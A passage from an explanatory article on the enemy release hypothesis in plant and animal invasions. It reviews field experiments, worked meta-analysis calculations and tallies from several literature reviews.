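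The soil results are also hard to interpret because sterilising soil kills the root fungi and bacteria that help a plant as well as the ones that harm it. The change in growth is therefore the harm from enemies minus the help from mutualists. Suppose that in the native range soil enemies reduce a seedling's growth by 5 grams and mutualists add 2. Sterilising the soil then raises growth by 3 grams. If enemies still reduce growth by 5 grams in the introduced range but better mutualists there add 5, sterilising has no effect. The plant would appear to have escaped its soil enemies completely, even though they are as harmful as before. Goldenrod could have gained better mutualists in Hungary, lost enemies there, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to remove only the harmful organisms, which is much harder than sterilising the soil.

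### Introduced plants that never became invasive

An experiment on tansy alone, however well designed, could not show that release from enemies makes a plant invasive. That would require the comparison Colautti and colleagues called for, between successful invaders and introduced species that stayed harmless. If release explains the difference, pesticide should help harmless plants more than invasive ones, which have already escaped their enemies and should benefit little.

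Dawson, Bottini and colleagues (2014) tested this in a garden in Bern, Switzerland, for *Little evidence for release from herbivores as a driver of plant invasiveness*. They grew 7 invasive species, 8 introduced species that are not invasive, and 14 natives, choosing species from the same plant families where possible. They treated half the plants with pesticides against insects and slugs for ten weeks, and fertilised half of the treated plants and half of the untreated ones.

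The plants weighed 1.1 grams more on average with pesticide, and this gain did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.23). Fertiliser did not change the gain either, which is some evidence against Blumenthal's suggestion that fast-growing plants on fertile ground gain most from losing enemies.

This result is limited evidence because the plants' enemies did them little harm. The gain of 1.1 grams was only about 4% of the average plant's weight. With an average effect that small, the effect could have been several times larger in one group than in another without the experiment detecting the difference. Dawson and colleagues also had to leave out plants that slugs had eaten completely before the treatments began, so the experiment missed some of the worst damage.

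Without pesticide, herbivores had damaged 20% of leaves on native plants, 13% on invasive plants and 7% on introduced plants that never became invasive. Less damage on invasive plants than on natives fits enemy release, but if low damage made plants invasive, the invasive plants should also have had less damage than the other introduced plants. The difference between native and invasive plants disappeared when Dawson and colleagues adjusted for plant size, since larger plants tended to have a smaller share of their leaves damaged.

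Adjusting for plant size is debatable. A plant's large size may explain why it has little damage, but it may also be a result of insects leaving the plant alone, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. The weights of the pesticide-treated plants avoid this problem, so they are better evidence, even though the effect was small.

Schultheis and her colleagues ran a larger test in an abandoned field in Michigan. They recorded damage on 61 species over three years in plots open to all enemies. Invasive plants had the most insect damage each year, though the difference from natives was statistically significant only in the first year. Of the ten species that insects damaged most, six were invasive, three were introduced but not invasive, and one was native.

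She then tested whether the damage mattered by keeping insects, browsing mammals and fungal disease away from some plants of 50 species for three years. Native, invasive and harmless introduced plants all benefited similarly. The invasive plants also tolerated damage no better than the others, so an unusual ability to regrow does not explain how they succeed while insects eat so much of them. In a separate greenhouse experiment, introduced plants suppressed a native grass more strongly than native plants did, which suggests that their advantage may lie in competition.

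Schultheis did find signs that release is temporary. Removing enemies helped long-established introduced species more than recent arrivals, which suggests that the older ones had acquired new enemies while the newer ones were still partly free of them. If so, an experiment on plants that arrived 150 years ago may come too late to detect the release that helped them spread. But the early arrivals may also have been different kinds of plants, such as crops and their weeds, and that alone could affect how many enemies they have.

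Both experiments took place only in the introduced range, so they could not measure how much the plants had escaped their original enemies. An invasive plant might gain as much from pesticide as its native neighbours do and still suffer far less from enemies than it did in its native range. The results count against the idea that invasive plants have an advantage over their neighbours because they have fewer enemies, which is the advantage that should matter most in competition.

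The harmless species in these experiments had all established wild populations, so they too were successful in one sense. Neither experiment included introduced species that died out, perhaps because local enemies destroyed them. Enemies could therefore affect which introduced plants establish, even if they have little influence on which established plants become invasive. One garden in Switzerland and one field in Michigan also cannot show how common release is, because estimating that requires averages across many such experiments.

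### A weevil that arrived three centuries late

Sometimes a natural enemy reaches its host's introduced range without any researcher's help. Gardeners brought dame's rocket, *Hesperis matronalis*, a mustard with showy flowers, from Europe to North America in the 1700s. It now grows wild across much of the continent, and several regions list it as invasive. A European weevil whose larvae eat its seeds was apparently absent from North America until 2018, when entomologists first recorded it in Guelph, Ontario.

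Ensing, Nelson and colleagues (2025, *Together again*) were studying the plant's populations near Kingston, Ontario, when they noticed that something had been eating the seeds. They found larvae in the fruits and used DNA to identify them as a weevil's. Each developing seed leaves a dent in the wall that divides the fruit, so the team could also count the seeds a plant would have had without the weevil.

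The weevil had attacked 98.8% of the 243 plants and eaten 76% of a plant's seeds on average. The median plant could have produced about 1,590 seeds but ripened 323. Large plants fared no better than small ones. These losses were much heavier than those of white campion in Europe, where a specialist moth destroys a quarter of the plant's fruit.

If the weevil was absent for three centuries, dame's rocket escaped a potentially serious enemy for most of its time in North America. But Ensing and colleagues did not measure how much seed the weevil eats in Europe, where the weevil's own enemies may keep it scarce, so the seed loss in Ontario may be greater than the loss the plant escaped. The weevil's arrival date is also slightly uncertain, because an unpublished thesis from 2006 reported seed damage without identifying the cause.

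It is also unclear whether losing three-quarters of its seeds will make dame's rocket rarer. The plant lives for only about two years and depends on seed to replace itself, so it should be more vulnerable than a long-lived shrub. But 323 seeds are far more than a plant needs to leave one successor, and if most seedlings die for lack of space, losing seeds may just reduce crowding among the remaining seedlings. The weevil has so far turned up in only a few parts of Ontario, Michigan and New York, so ecologists could still count dame's rocket in places the weevil has not reached and count again after it arrives.

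## Meta-analyses of plants and their herbivores

Dozens of studies have compared the insects on native and introduced plants. Some found that insects do far less damage to introduced plants than to natives, and others found that they do far more. Three meta-analyses, published in 2006, 2010 and 2016, averaged such studies. The two that covered the number of insect species found fewer on introduced plants, but the three reached different results on damage. Part of the difference comes from choices that researchers make before averaging the results.

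### How a meta-analysis works

Researchers usually begin a meta-analysis by searching a database of journal articles and selecting the studies that meet certain criteria, such as having sampled native and introduced plants by the same method. These criteria can affect the result as much as the calculations do, because studies that don't meet them are left out.

Researchers then calculate an effect size for each study, such as the log response ratio or Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the members of each group vary. Suppose native species lose an average of 12% of their leaf area and introduced species lose 8%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each group. Then *g* is 4/5, or 0.8, before a small correction for sample size.

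Each effect size also needs a variance, which measures how much it could differ from the true value by chance. For Hedges' *g* the variance is approximately

v = (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of native and introduced species in the study. The variance is large when a study covers few species. Researchers therefore weight each study by 1/v, so that large studies count for more. Here are three invented studies of leaf damage, in which a positive *g* means more damage on native plants:

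| Study | Native and introduced species | *g* | Variance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 50 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 78% |
| B | 11 and 11 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 5 | 16% |
| C | 5 and 5 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 2 | 6% |

A simple average of the three effects is 0.8. The weighted average is (25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.4)/32 = 0.37, much closer to the result of the largest study. Its standard error is the square root of 1/32, or 0.18, which gives a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.72. Zero lies just outside the interval, so natives appear to suffer more damage.

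That calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same true difference. To check this, researchers square each study's distance from the average, multiply the square by the study's weight and add up the results. The sum, called Q, is 3.77 here. If only chance separated the studies, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one, which is 2. The share of Q above that value, (3.77 − 2)/3.77 = 47%, is called I². It estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance.

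Real differences between studies are likely in ecology, since there is no reason for insects to spare an introduced oak and an introduced thistle equally. A random-effects model allows for these differences by adding an extra variance to every study. In this example the extra variance is about 0.15, which reduces study A's share of the weight to 54% and raises study C's to 16%. The average becomes 0.57, and the interval widens to between −0.06 and 1.20. Because the interval now includes zero, the result is no longer statistically significant.

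Studies can differ widely in their results even when their average is precise. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* combined 240 studies of how well introduced plants perform in the presence of native species or in diverse native communities. The plants performed worse under these conditions, with a *g* of −0.77 and a narrow interval from −0.86 to −0.67. However, I² was 97.5%, which means that nearly all the variation in results reflected real differences among studies rather than sampling error. The average is therefore well established but a poor guide to how any particular plant will perform. *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species* found no overall difference in leaf defences between the home and introduced ranges of invasive plants, but the results varied in ways that factors other than range could explain, so an average near zero may hide real differences.

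The last step is to check whether unpublished studies would change the answer. Small studies are easier to publish if they find a large difference, so the published ones may overstate the effect. Among the invented studies, the smallest has the largest effect, which fits this pattern. Suppose that two more teams each compared five native with five introduced species, found no difference and never published. Including their results would lower the random-effects average from 0.57 to 0.34. But the smallest study could have the largest effect even if no studies are missing, because researchers may do small, intensive studies on plants where they have reason to expect a large effect.

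### Fewer insects, and perhaps less damage

Before 2006, reviewers of enemy release in plants summarised studies in words or counted how many supported the hypothesis. Liu and Stiling then used meta-analysis to test separate parts of the hypothesis for plants and their herbivores.

Their clearest result was that significantly more insect species were found on plants in their native ranges than in their introduced ranges. The missing insects were disproportionately specialists and insects that feed on flowers, fruits or seeds. Specialists are the enemies that plants should escape under the original hypothesis. The loss of seed-eaters should matter most to short-lived plants such as dame's rocket.

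Liu and Stiling found that native plants suffered more herbivore damage than invasive plants of the same genus growing in the same region. When they compared plants in their native and introduced ranges, damage was only marginally greater in the native range. They thought this was probably because so few studies had made this comparison. A shortage of studies could reasonably explain why a difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but not why it was small, because having fewer studies makes an average less certain without making it smaller.

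Too few studies had examined how herbivores affect plant populations to draw any conclusion. The 2006 results therefore support the claims that introduced plants lose enemies and, less firmly, that they suffer less damage, but not the claim that they become more abundant as a result. Liu and Stiling called for experiments that exclude herbivores and track survival, growth and reproduction throughout a plant's life, and for comparisons that include introduced species that never became invasive.

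Even the result for insect species should be treated with some caution. Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016) point out in *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* that the studies behind this result covered a limited number of plants and used methods ranging from anecdotal observations to years of fieldwork. Unequal research effort could therefore account for part of the apparent loss, as with animal parasites.

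### Invasive plants and their native neighbours

Chun, van Kleunen and Dawson (2010), in *The role of enemy release, tolerance and resistance in plant invasions*, used meta-analysis to test whether invasive plants suffer less damage than native ones, whether they perform better when enemies are present, and whether they tolerate damage better, losing less growth or reproduction when attacked.

None of the three predictions held. Overall, invasive plants did not suffer less damage than natives. Enemies also reduced the performance of invasive plants more than that of natives, so Chun and colleagues concluded that invasive plants are less tolerant of damage.

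Although enemies reduced the performance of invasive plants more than that of natives, the two groups did not differ overall in performance when enemies were present. In an invented example, an invasive plant grows to 20 grams without enemies and 14 grams with them, while a native grows to 16 grams without enemies and 14 grams with them. Enemies reduce the invasive plant's growth by 30% and the native's by only 12.5%, but the two end up the same size.

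If real plants resemble this example, invasive plants have an advantage unrelated to escaping enemies, and local enemies remove it. This is nearly the reverse of community enemy release and fits the biotic resistance hypothesis better. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, had reached a similar conclusion from 63 field experiments on more than 100 introduced plant species. Native herbivores suppressed the introduced plants, while introduced herbivores increased their abundance. Parker and colleagues suggested that plants are especially vulnerable to generalists they have not evolved to resist. Introduced plants meet such generalists among the native herbivores of their new home, and native plants meet them when people bring in foreign livestock or pests. Neither the two meta-analyses nor the exclusion experiments in Bern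 and Michigan rule out biogeographic release.

### Insects and damage in 68 datasets

Meijer and colleagues suspected that earlier reviews had reached conflicting results because they mixed very different hosts and enemies. Their own review covered only plants and plant-eating insects, and drew on 68 datasets from 44 articles published between 1974 and 2015, covering more than 700 plant species. They ran separate analyses for the number of insect species, the number of individual insects (which they call insect load) and the level of damage, and also separated community comparisons from biogeographic ones.

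Only 42 of the 68 datasets contributed to the averages. The plant species was the unit of analysis, so a dataset with only one native or only one introduced species lacked the variation between species needed to calculate an effect size. In this table, a positive *g* means more insects or more damage on native plants, or on plants in their native range.

| Measure | Comparison | Datasets found | Datasets averaged | Average *g* | 95% interval |
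|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect species | Community | 22 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Insect species | Biogeographic | 11 | 4 | 1.59 | −0.19 to 3.37 |
| Individual insects | Community | 14 | 10 | 0.29 | about −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Individual insects | Biogeographic | 4 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.05 to 1.10 |
| Damage | Community | 13 | 8 | 0.91 | −1.89 to 3.70 |
| Damage | Biogeographic | 4 | 0 | – | – |

The third interval is reconstructed from the published test statistic. The printed interval must be a misprint, because it ends at 0.17, below the average it should contain.

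Native plants clearly have more insect species than introduced plants growing in the same places. The paper reports no test of how much its 16 datasets disagree, but a rough test using the published effects shows no more variation than chance would produce. Missing studies are unlikely to overturn the result. The nine smallest datasets, each with 12 plant species or fewer, have larger effects, with a simple average of about 1.2. But they carry only 14% of the weight, and the seven larger datasets alone still give a weighted average of 0.63.

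The biogeographic result for insect species is harder to judge. Meijer's abstract calls it significant, but the paper gives p = 0.08, and one reviewer had objected to this kind of overstatement before publication, according to PeerJ's *Review History*. Another reviewer questioned the decision to leave out single-species datasets, which made a large difference to this result. In all 11 datasets, the native range had more insect species. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,000. The evidence for a loss is therefore stronger than the p-value implies, at least for the plants that researchers chose to study. Several of the single-species datasets come from searches for biological control agents, which tend to start with weeds that seem to lack insects.

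In the analysis of individual insects, none of the four biogeographic datasets showed a significant difference on its own, but their average did. About 86% of the weight comes from two of them, a survey of 13 members of the daisy family that lack seed-eating insects in New Zealand and data on 12 species from Meijer's earlier study, *Phytophagous Insects on Native and Non-Native Host Plants*. These are too few datasets to support a general claim. In the meta-analysis in her dissertation, Schultheis analysed only categories with at least five studies, a rule that would have excluded both of Meijer's biogeographic averages.

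In the community comparison, which used ten datasets, the number of individual insects did not differ significantly between native and introduced plants. One dataset was Meijer's own unpublished work. Meijer had shaken low branches of eight native and four introduced species over a sheet for ten seconds and counted the plant-eating insects that fell out. A PeerJ reviewer found this method too crude, partly because nobody had identified the insects to species and some groups contain both plant-eaters and predators. The effect in this dataset was close to zero, so leaving it out would hardly have changed the average.

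Introduced plants could easily have fewer insect species without having fewer insects. For example, if a native tree has 15 insect species with 20 individuals each and an introduced tree has 5 species with 60 each, both trees have 300 insects. Most plant-eating insects feed on only one plant genus or species, so few of the insects in a new region can use an introduced plant at first. Those that can may find a large food supply with few competitors and become very common. After apple trees reached North America about 400 years ago, the apple maggot, a fly whose larvae had fed on native hawthorn fruit, spread to apples.

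### One extreme result

The average for damage is 0.91, higher than the average for insect species, but its interval is so wide (−1.89 to 3.70) that the average is nearly uninformative. A rough calculation from the published effects suggests that about three-quarters of the variation between the eight datasets is real disagreement, even though the review was restricted to plants and insects.

One dataset has an effect size of 10.28, more than nine times the next largest positive effect. It comes from a 2007 study in which Liu, Stiling and a colleague followed their own advice to compare native, invasive and harmless introduced plants of the same genus. The difference in damage was only 0.14 in the study's units, but Hedges' *g* divides that difference by the variation within each group, and damage barely varied. With only two native and four introduced species, such low variation could easily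 be due to chance.

Without this dataset, the recalculated average is about 0.2, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.1. Another dataset, with six native and six introduced species, is an outlier in the opposite direction, at −2.31. If both are removed, the remaining six datasets average about 0.5, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, and natives would appear to suffer significantly more damage. Researchers should not discard studies for having extreme results, so 0.5 is not a better estimate than the published one. But the finding of no significant difference is fragile because it depends on two datasets that together cover only 18 plant species.

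Meijer and colleagues did not average the four biogeographic datasets on damage because each covered only one plant. All four plants (Norway maple, creeping thistle, St John's wort and white campion) had more damage in the native range. Less damage in the introduced range does not necessarily mean better performance. The article on creeping thistle is titled *Enemy release does not increase performance of Cirsium arvense in New Zealand*.

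### Why the reviews disagree about damage

Liu and Stiling found less damage on invasive plants than on natives, but Chun and colleagues did not. The most obvious difference between the two analyses is that Liu and Stiling compared plants of the same genus, while Chun's team included natives that were not closely related to the invaders. Unrelated plants differ in many ways that affect insects, and those differences could hide a real escape from enemies.

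However, Chun's team tested this explanation and found that relatedness to the natives affected neither the damage to invasive plants nor the reduction in their performance. Later fieldwork is consistent with this result. In *Enemy damage of exotic plant species is similar to that of natives*, Dostál, Allan and colleagues compared nine pairs of introduced and native plants from the same genus at sites in the Czech Republic. They looked for signs of nine kinds of enemy, including rust fungi, aphids and stem-boring larvae, and estimated how much leaf and fruit the plants had lost. Introduced and native plants had similar damage on both fertile and poor soils.

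A more likely cause of the conflict is the small number of studies available in 2006. Of the 13 community datasets on damage that Meijer's team later found, only two had appeared by then. One leans slightly against enemy release (−0.17) and the other supports it (0.61). Liu and Stiling used different selection rules and so had other studies to draw on, but the literature was still small enough that a few plants could decide the result. Chun's team had four more years of publications. The two conclusions may also be closer than they sound, because a modest true difference could be significant in one set of studies and not in another.

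Meijer's result cannot settle the question because many of its datasets compare natives with introduced plants in general, whereas Chun's team, like Liu and Stiling, studied invasive plants. Averages of published damage figures also usually don't adjust for plant size. In the Bern experiment, the lower damage on invasive plants disappeared after Dawson and colleagues made that adjustment.

Newer studies of paired plants have not ended the disagreement. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 47 pairs of invasive and native plants in China, in which the invasive plants had significantly less leaf damage. The sample is much larger than the nine Czech pairs, and the result is in the opposite direction.

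Differences in when the plants arrived might reconcile some of these results. Seven of the nine introduced species in the Czech study had been in Central Europe for more than a century when Dostál's team examined them, long enough to acquire new enemies. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, reports that introduced plants in Europe support more leaf miners, gall midges and aphids the longer they have been established and the more widely they have spread, until they have about as many kinds of these insects as native plants do. Relatedness to native plants made little difference in that research too. Meijer's team could not account for time since introduction. If it matters as much as the European data suggest, the average damage in a meta-analysis depends partly on how many of its plants arrived recently.

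## Three reviews of the whole literature

Enemy release is the best-known explanation for invasions among ecologists. In a survey, 357 invasion biologists were asked to choose up to three familiar hypotheses from a list of 33, and 42% chose enemy release, more than chose any other (Jeschke and Heger 2018, *Invasion Biology*). Heger and colleagues list 38 reviews and meta-analyses of the hypothesis published by January 2024.

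The meta-analyses by Liu and Stiling, Chun's team and Meijer's team covered only plants. Three other reviews covered both plants and animals. The 2004 review included 25 studies, the 2014 review 176 tests and the 2023 review 691 comparisons. The first two counted how many results supported the hypothesis, while the third averaged the effect sizes.

### The first 25 studies

Colautti and colleagues searched the previous ten years of ecological literature and classified each study as supporting enemy release, finding no effect, or finding the reverse.

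| Comparison | Studies | Support | No effect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biogeographic | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Community | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Fifteen of the 25 studies (60%) supported the hypothesis, but that share depends heavily on how many studies of each kind there were. If there had been twice as many community comparisons, with the same pattern of results, it would have been 50%.

The biogeographic result of 11 out of 12 is also weaker than it sounds. One of the 11, on ten aquatic invertebrates, found fewer parasite species in the introduced range, but average prevalence there was more than twice as high. Only four of the 12 studies removed enemies to see whether the host benefited. Beachgrass did not benefit, and soapbush benefited only in forest. The other two experiments, on black cherry and on spotted knapweed, a European weed of North American grassland, supported release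 without such conditions, but both sterilised the soil, which kills helpful organisms as well as harmful ones. The tally counts the knapweed study as one result in favour, although the effect of sterilising ranged from a 24% loss of growth to a 900% gain, depending on the population.

Each of the four supportive community studies compared one introduced species with one native. Seven studies compared more species, including one of 767 grasses, and none found that enemies affected the introduced species less. Colautti and colleagues suggested that researchers who study a single pair may well choose an invader that already looks free of enemies, and suspected that studies finding no difference were also harder to publish. Both biases would favour the hypothesis, yet the community studies were evenly split. Colautti and colleagues offered at least eight explanations for why the biogeographic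 studies gave different results, and proposed that ecologists should assume introduced species are no freer of enemies than natives until shown otherwise.

### Falling support for six hypotheses

Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, compared enemy release with five other hypotheses about invasions. They scored 371 tests by common criteria instead of accepting each paper's own conclusion, because two teams with similar data can reach opposite conclusions if they define a hypothesis differently. They also compared the earlier and later halves of the tests of each hypothesis to look for a trend over time.

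| Hypothesis | Claim | Tests | Supportive | Fall in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasional meltdown | Invaders help further species to invade | 30 | 77% | 41 |
| Novel weapons | Invaders have a harmful trait, such as a toxin, that is new to native species | 23 | 74% | 25 |
| Enemy release | A lack of enemies helps species to invade | 106 | 54% | 10 |
| Biotic resistance | Ecosystems with more species resist invaders better | 129 | 29% | 5 |
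| Tens rule | About 10% of species pass each stage of an invasion | 74 | 28% | 10 |
| Island susceptibility | Invaders do better on islands than on continents | 9 | 11% | 25 |

Biotic resistance here concerns the number of species in an ecosystem, not the generalist enemies that the term sometimes refers to.

Support fell for all six hypotheses, and the overall fall was statistically significant. The evidence of a fall for enemy release alone is weak, because a ten-point difference between two groups of about 53 tests could easily arise by chance.

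Because the six hypotheses concern such different things, the general decline probably reflects how scientists work more than any change in the invasions themselves. Similar declines have appeared in medicine and psychology. One explanation is that journals prefer supportive results until an idea is established, and only then become interested in contrary ones. In that case, the early literature was misleading even about the species it covered. Another explanation is that researchers first notice an effect in the species where it is strongest and only later look for it elsewhere. The early results could then be correct but a poor guide to other species.

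Overall support for enemy release could also fall because the mix of study types changes. Suppose that 60% of biogeographic comparisons support the hypothesis and 30% of all other tests do. If biogeographic comparisons fall from half of the literature to a quarter, overall support drops from 45% to 37.5%, even though the rate of support within each type of study stays the same.

### Dividing the hypothesis

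A single study can test whether insects eat less of one introduced shrub than of its native relatives, but it cannot test a claim as broad as "the absence of enemies is a cause of invasion success". So Heger and Jeschke divided enemy release into a hierarchy of narrower hypotheses and assigned each test to the hypothesis it addressed. They presented the method in *Testing major invasion hypotheses with the Hierarchy-of-Hypotheses approach*, a 2014 conference talk, and published the full analysis the same year.

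They weighted each of the 176 tests by its method and by the number of species it covered, because a survey of many species is better evidence of how general an effect is, while an experiment is better evidence of its cause. After weighting, 36% of the evidence supported the broad hypothesis, 43% cast doubt on it, and about a fifth was undecided. The talk called the overall picture "quite blurry", but some of the narrower hypotheses had clear support and others had hardly any.

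Such weights are hard to set because there is no obvious way to decide how many extra species are worth as much as a better method. Jeschke and Heger abandoned the weights in 2018 after other contributors to their book criticised them. Instead, they checked separately whether the results depended on a study's method, its setting, its number of species or its number of replicates. They also added 52 newer studies, for a total of 163 studies containing 248 tests. Now 40% supported the broad hypothesis and only 26% questioned it.

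The fall in opposition from 43% to 26% came mainly from a change in counting. In 2014 a paper that reported three tests was counted three times, but in 2018 it was counted once, on the broad hypothesis. A paper that found fewer parasites but no gain in growth might therefore count once as undecided instead of once for and once against. When Jeschke and Heger merged the original 176 tests in this way, 111 remained, of which 42% were supportive, 35% undecided and 23% opposed. Replacing one reasonable counting rule with another was thus enough to shift the same papers from leaning against enemy release to leaning for it. *When the novelty wears off*, a 2025 paper on invasive plants and their enemies, still describes the evidence against the hypothesis as more numerous, which was true of the 2014 count but not of the 2018 one.

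Jeschke and Heger took the drop from 42% to 40% as a sign that support was still declining. By subtraction, roughly 35% of the 52 new studies supported the hypothesis. With so few studies, the difference from 42% could easily be due to chance.

The results for the narrower claims are more informative than either total:

| Claim | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Introduced species suffer less from enemies | 48% of tests support |
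| They suffer less than in their native range | 60% support |
| They suffer less from specialists | 50% support |
| They suffer less from generalists | None of 6 support |
| They perform better as a result | 24% support, 54% question |
| They perform better than native species as a result | 72% question |
| Enemy release sets invasive species apart from harmless introduced ones | 80% of 15 question |

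Twelve of the 15 tests that compared invasive species with harmless introduced ones went against the hypothesis. This is a serious problem for enemy release as an explanation of why only some introduced species become invasive. But 15 is a small number of tests, and the studies defined "invasive" differently. Some counted only species that do ecological damage, while others counted any species that was common and spreading.

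Introduced species most clearly escape specialist enemies, but Jeschke and Heger found no study in the tally that tested whether escaping specialists in particular improved performance. They proposed narrowing the hypothesis to that claim, though the definition that they and others published in 2024 is much broader.

Field observations tended to support enemy release, while experiments tended to cast doubt on it. The pattern was similar when the review analysed enemy loss and performance separately, so it did not arise just because experiments more often examine performance. An ecologist who trusts experiments will suspect that other factors, such as soil or plant size, produced many of the supportive observations. Jeschke and Heger suggest instead that field conditions, such as a good supply of nutrients, strengthen release in a way that a garden experiment misses. The tally can't show which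 interpretation is right, but an exclusion experiment in the field could.

Supportive studies also tended to cover more species, whereas the community comparisons in 2004 showed the opposite pattern. This tendency held only among observational studies, which covered an average of 21.6 species, compared with 5.8 for experiments.

### 691 comparisons

Zeng, Schembri and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the differences in a preprint, *How strong is enemy release?*, using 691 comparisons that covered plants, animals and algae, on land and in water. In 311 biogeographic comparisons, introduced populations experienced on average 30% of the enemy pressure on the same species in its native range. In 380 community comparisons, introduced species experienced 57% of the pressure on native species of the same genus.

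As in the earlier reviews, escape is clearer in comparisons between ranges than in comparisons between neighbours. But an average of 57% is much more favourable to enemy release than the even split among community studies in 2004 or Chun's finding that invasive plants suffer no less damage than natives. Limiting the comparison to close relatives may have raised the average, although Chun's team found that relatedness made no difference. The 57% also includes counts of enemy species, which show a larger contrast than damage does.

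In 36% of the 691 comparisons, enemy pressure was higher on the introduced population than on the native one. So although introduced populations face much less enemy pressure on average, a land manager cannot safely assume that a particular weed has escaped its enemies.

The effect also depended on what researchers had measured. It was strong for enemy diversity, intermediate for the damage enemies did, and not statistically significant for host fitness, meaning how well the host survives and reproduces. One would expect this order if many of the missing enemies had done little harm, or if the remaining ones did more harm once their competitors were gone.

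However, the effect on fitness would be smaller than the effect on damage even if the enemy release hypothesis were correct. Suppose insects eat 12% of a plant's leaves in its native range and 3% in its introduced range, and each 1% of leaf lost reduces seed production by 1% of its maximum. Damage falls by three-quarters, but seed production rises only from 88% to 97% of its maximum, a gain of about 10%. On the log scale, damage changes by 1.39 and seed production by 0.10. The gain would be easy to miss because soil, weather and competition also affect seed production. It could still matter, since if nothing else limits a population, growing by an extra 10% in each generation makes it nearly seven times as large after 20 generations as it would otherwise have been.

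The missing fitness effect is therefore evidence against a large and general benefit from losing enemies, but not evidence that there is no benefit. If introduced species typically doubled their seed production by escaping enemies, the effect should have shown up in a review of this size, unless very few of its comparisons measured fitness.

Introduced molluscs and fish had escaped their enemies more than average, and introduced insects and algae less. Jeschke and Heger had found no significant difference among plants, invertebrates and vertebrates, but they grouped molluscs with insects, and fish with birds and mammals, so differences like these could have cancelled out. They also had only 19 studies of invertebrates and 19 of vertebrates, compared with 122 of plants.

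Molluscs and fish mostly live in water, and an earlier analysis by Lafferty, Torchin and Kuris found more escape from parasites in water than on land. But algae are also mostly aquatic, so water alone can't explain the pattern. Another possible explanation is that researchers measure different things in different hosts. Studies of fish and molluscs often count parasite species, the measure that shows the largest effect, and that alone could make these animals appear to have escaped more.

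### Why tallies and averages can disagree

A tally can miss a real effect if most studies are too small to detect it. Suppose introduced plants truly have 61% as much leaf damage as natives, a log ratio of −0.5, and ten studies each estimate that log ratio with a standard error of 0.35. Only about three of the ten will find a statistically significant difference, so the tally will show 30% support and most readers will conclude that the hypothesis has failed. Averaging the ten estimates reduces the standard error to 0.11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75% for damage on introduced plants relative to natives. Another 90 studies of the same size would leave the tally at about 30% but narrow the interval to between 57% and 65%.

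Jeschke and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring a clear trend in a small sample as undecided rather than as evidence against the hypothesis. But undecided studies still do not count as support, so a literature full of small studies will look unconvincing even if their results are consistent.

A tally also leaves out the size of the effects. Suppose that in six comparisons introduced plants have 20% as much damage as natives, and in four they have 150%. The tally of six to four looks close, but the average log ratio is −0.80, which means that introduced plants have 45% as much damage as natives on average. A similar pattern probably explains how Zeng and colleagues found such a large average escape when more than a third of their comparisons went the other way.

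An average can include only studies whose reported results fit a common scale. Jeschke and colleagues chose to tally because no single scale fitted all six of their hypotheses. Even a precise average can combine unlike measures, such as the number of worms in a fish and the damage to a leaf.

For enemy loss, these differences make the average more informative than the tally. The large average escape that Zeng and colleagues found is compatible with a tally in which only 48% of tests are supportive.

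The tally and the average agree on performance. Only 24% of tests supported the claim that introduced species do better because they have fewer enemies, and the average effect on fitness was not significant. If the tally had missed a benefit only because samples were small, averaging should have revealed it. The reviews draw on many of the same studies, so they do not confirm each other independently. But together they suggest that the benefit is either small in most species or large in only a few, and it seems to be large for soapbush in the Hawaiian forest.

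## Why losing enemies often brings no measurable advantage

Most introduced species that ecologists have examined have lost enemies, but few have demonstrably benefited. For the last six cases in this table, researchers used the most direct test, removing enemies in both ranges.

| Case | What researchers measured | Enemy loss | Better performance because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 animal species | Parasite species, prevalence | Yes | No data |
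| European starling in North America | Species of parasitic worm | Doubtful | No data |
| 473 European plants in the United States | Fungi, viruses, weed listings | Yes, mainly of fungi | Only a link with weed lists |
| 16 European plants in Australia | Leaf damage | Yes | No data |
| White campion in North America | Smut, fruit-eating moth, population size | Yes | No clear difference in population size |
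| Green crab on several coasts | Castrators, shell width, catch | Yes | Larger crabs, but the cause is uncertain |
| European beachgrass in California | Root enemies, growth in sterilised soil | Yes | No |
| Soapbush in Hawaii | Survival with and without pesticides | Yes | Yes, in forest |
| Cheatgrass in the United States | Seedlings with and without rodents | Rodents present but harmless | Yes, more seedlings |
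| Tansy in the United States | Growth without insects or soil organisms | Insects only | Yes, but about a sixth of the difference in size |
| Canada goldenrod in Europe | Growth without insects or soil organisms | Soil organisms only | Perhaps, in seedlings |
| Houndstongue in North America | Population growth, with insects and disturbance varied | Yes | Yes, but small |
| Oak gall wasp | Survival with and without its enemies | Yes | Yes, but small |

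Six experiments are too few to show how often enemy release happens. The soapbush and cheatgrass experiments clearly support it. Goldenrod may have gained better mutualists instead of losing enemies, and in the other three cases escape from enemies explains only a small part of the invader's success.

*Insights from community ecology into the role of enemy release* (Prior, Powell and colleagues, 2014) describes the gall wasp experiment that Prior ran with Hellmann. Prior and Hellmann protected some wasps from parasitoids, insects whose larvae grow inside other insects and kill them. Even the protected wasps survived better in the introduced range than in the native one. This difference, which may be due to more suitable oaks, added more to the wasp's survival in the introduced range than the weaker attack by parasitoids did. A survey alone would have supported enemy release, because the wasp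 lives at higher densities in its introduced range and parasitoids attack it less there.

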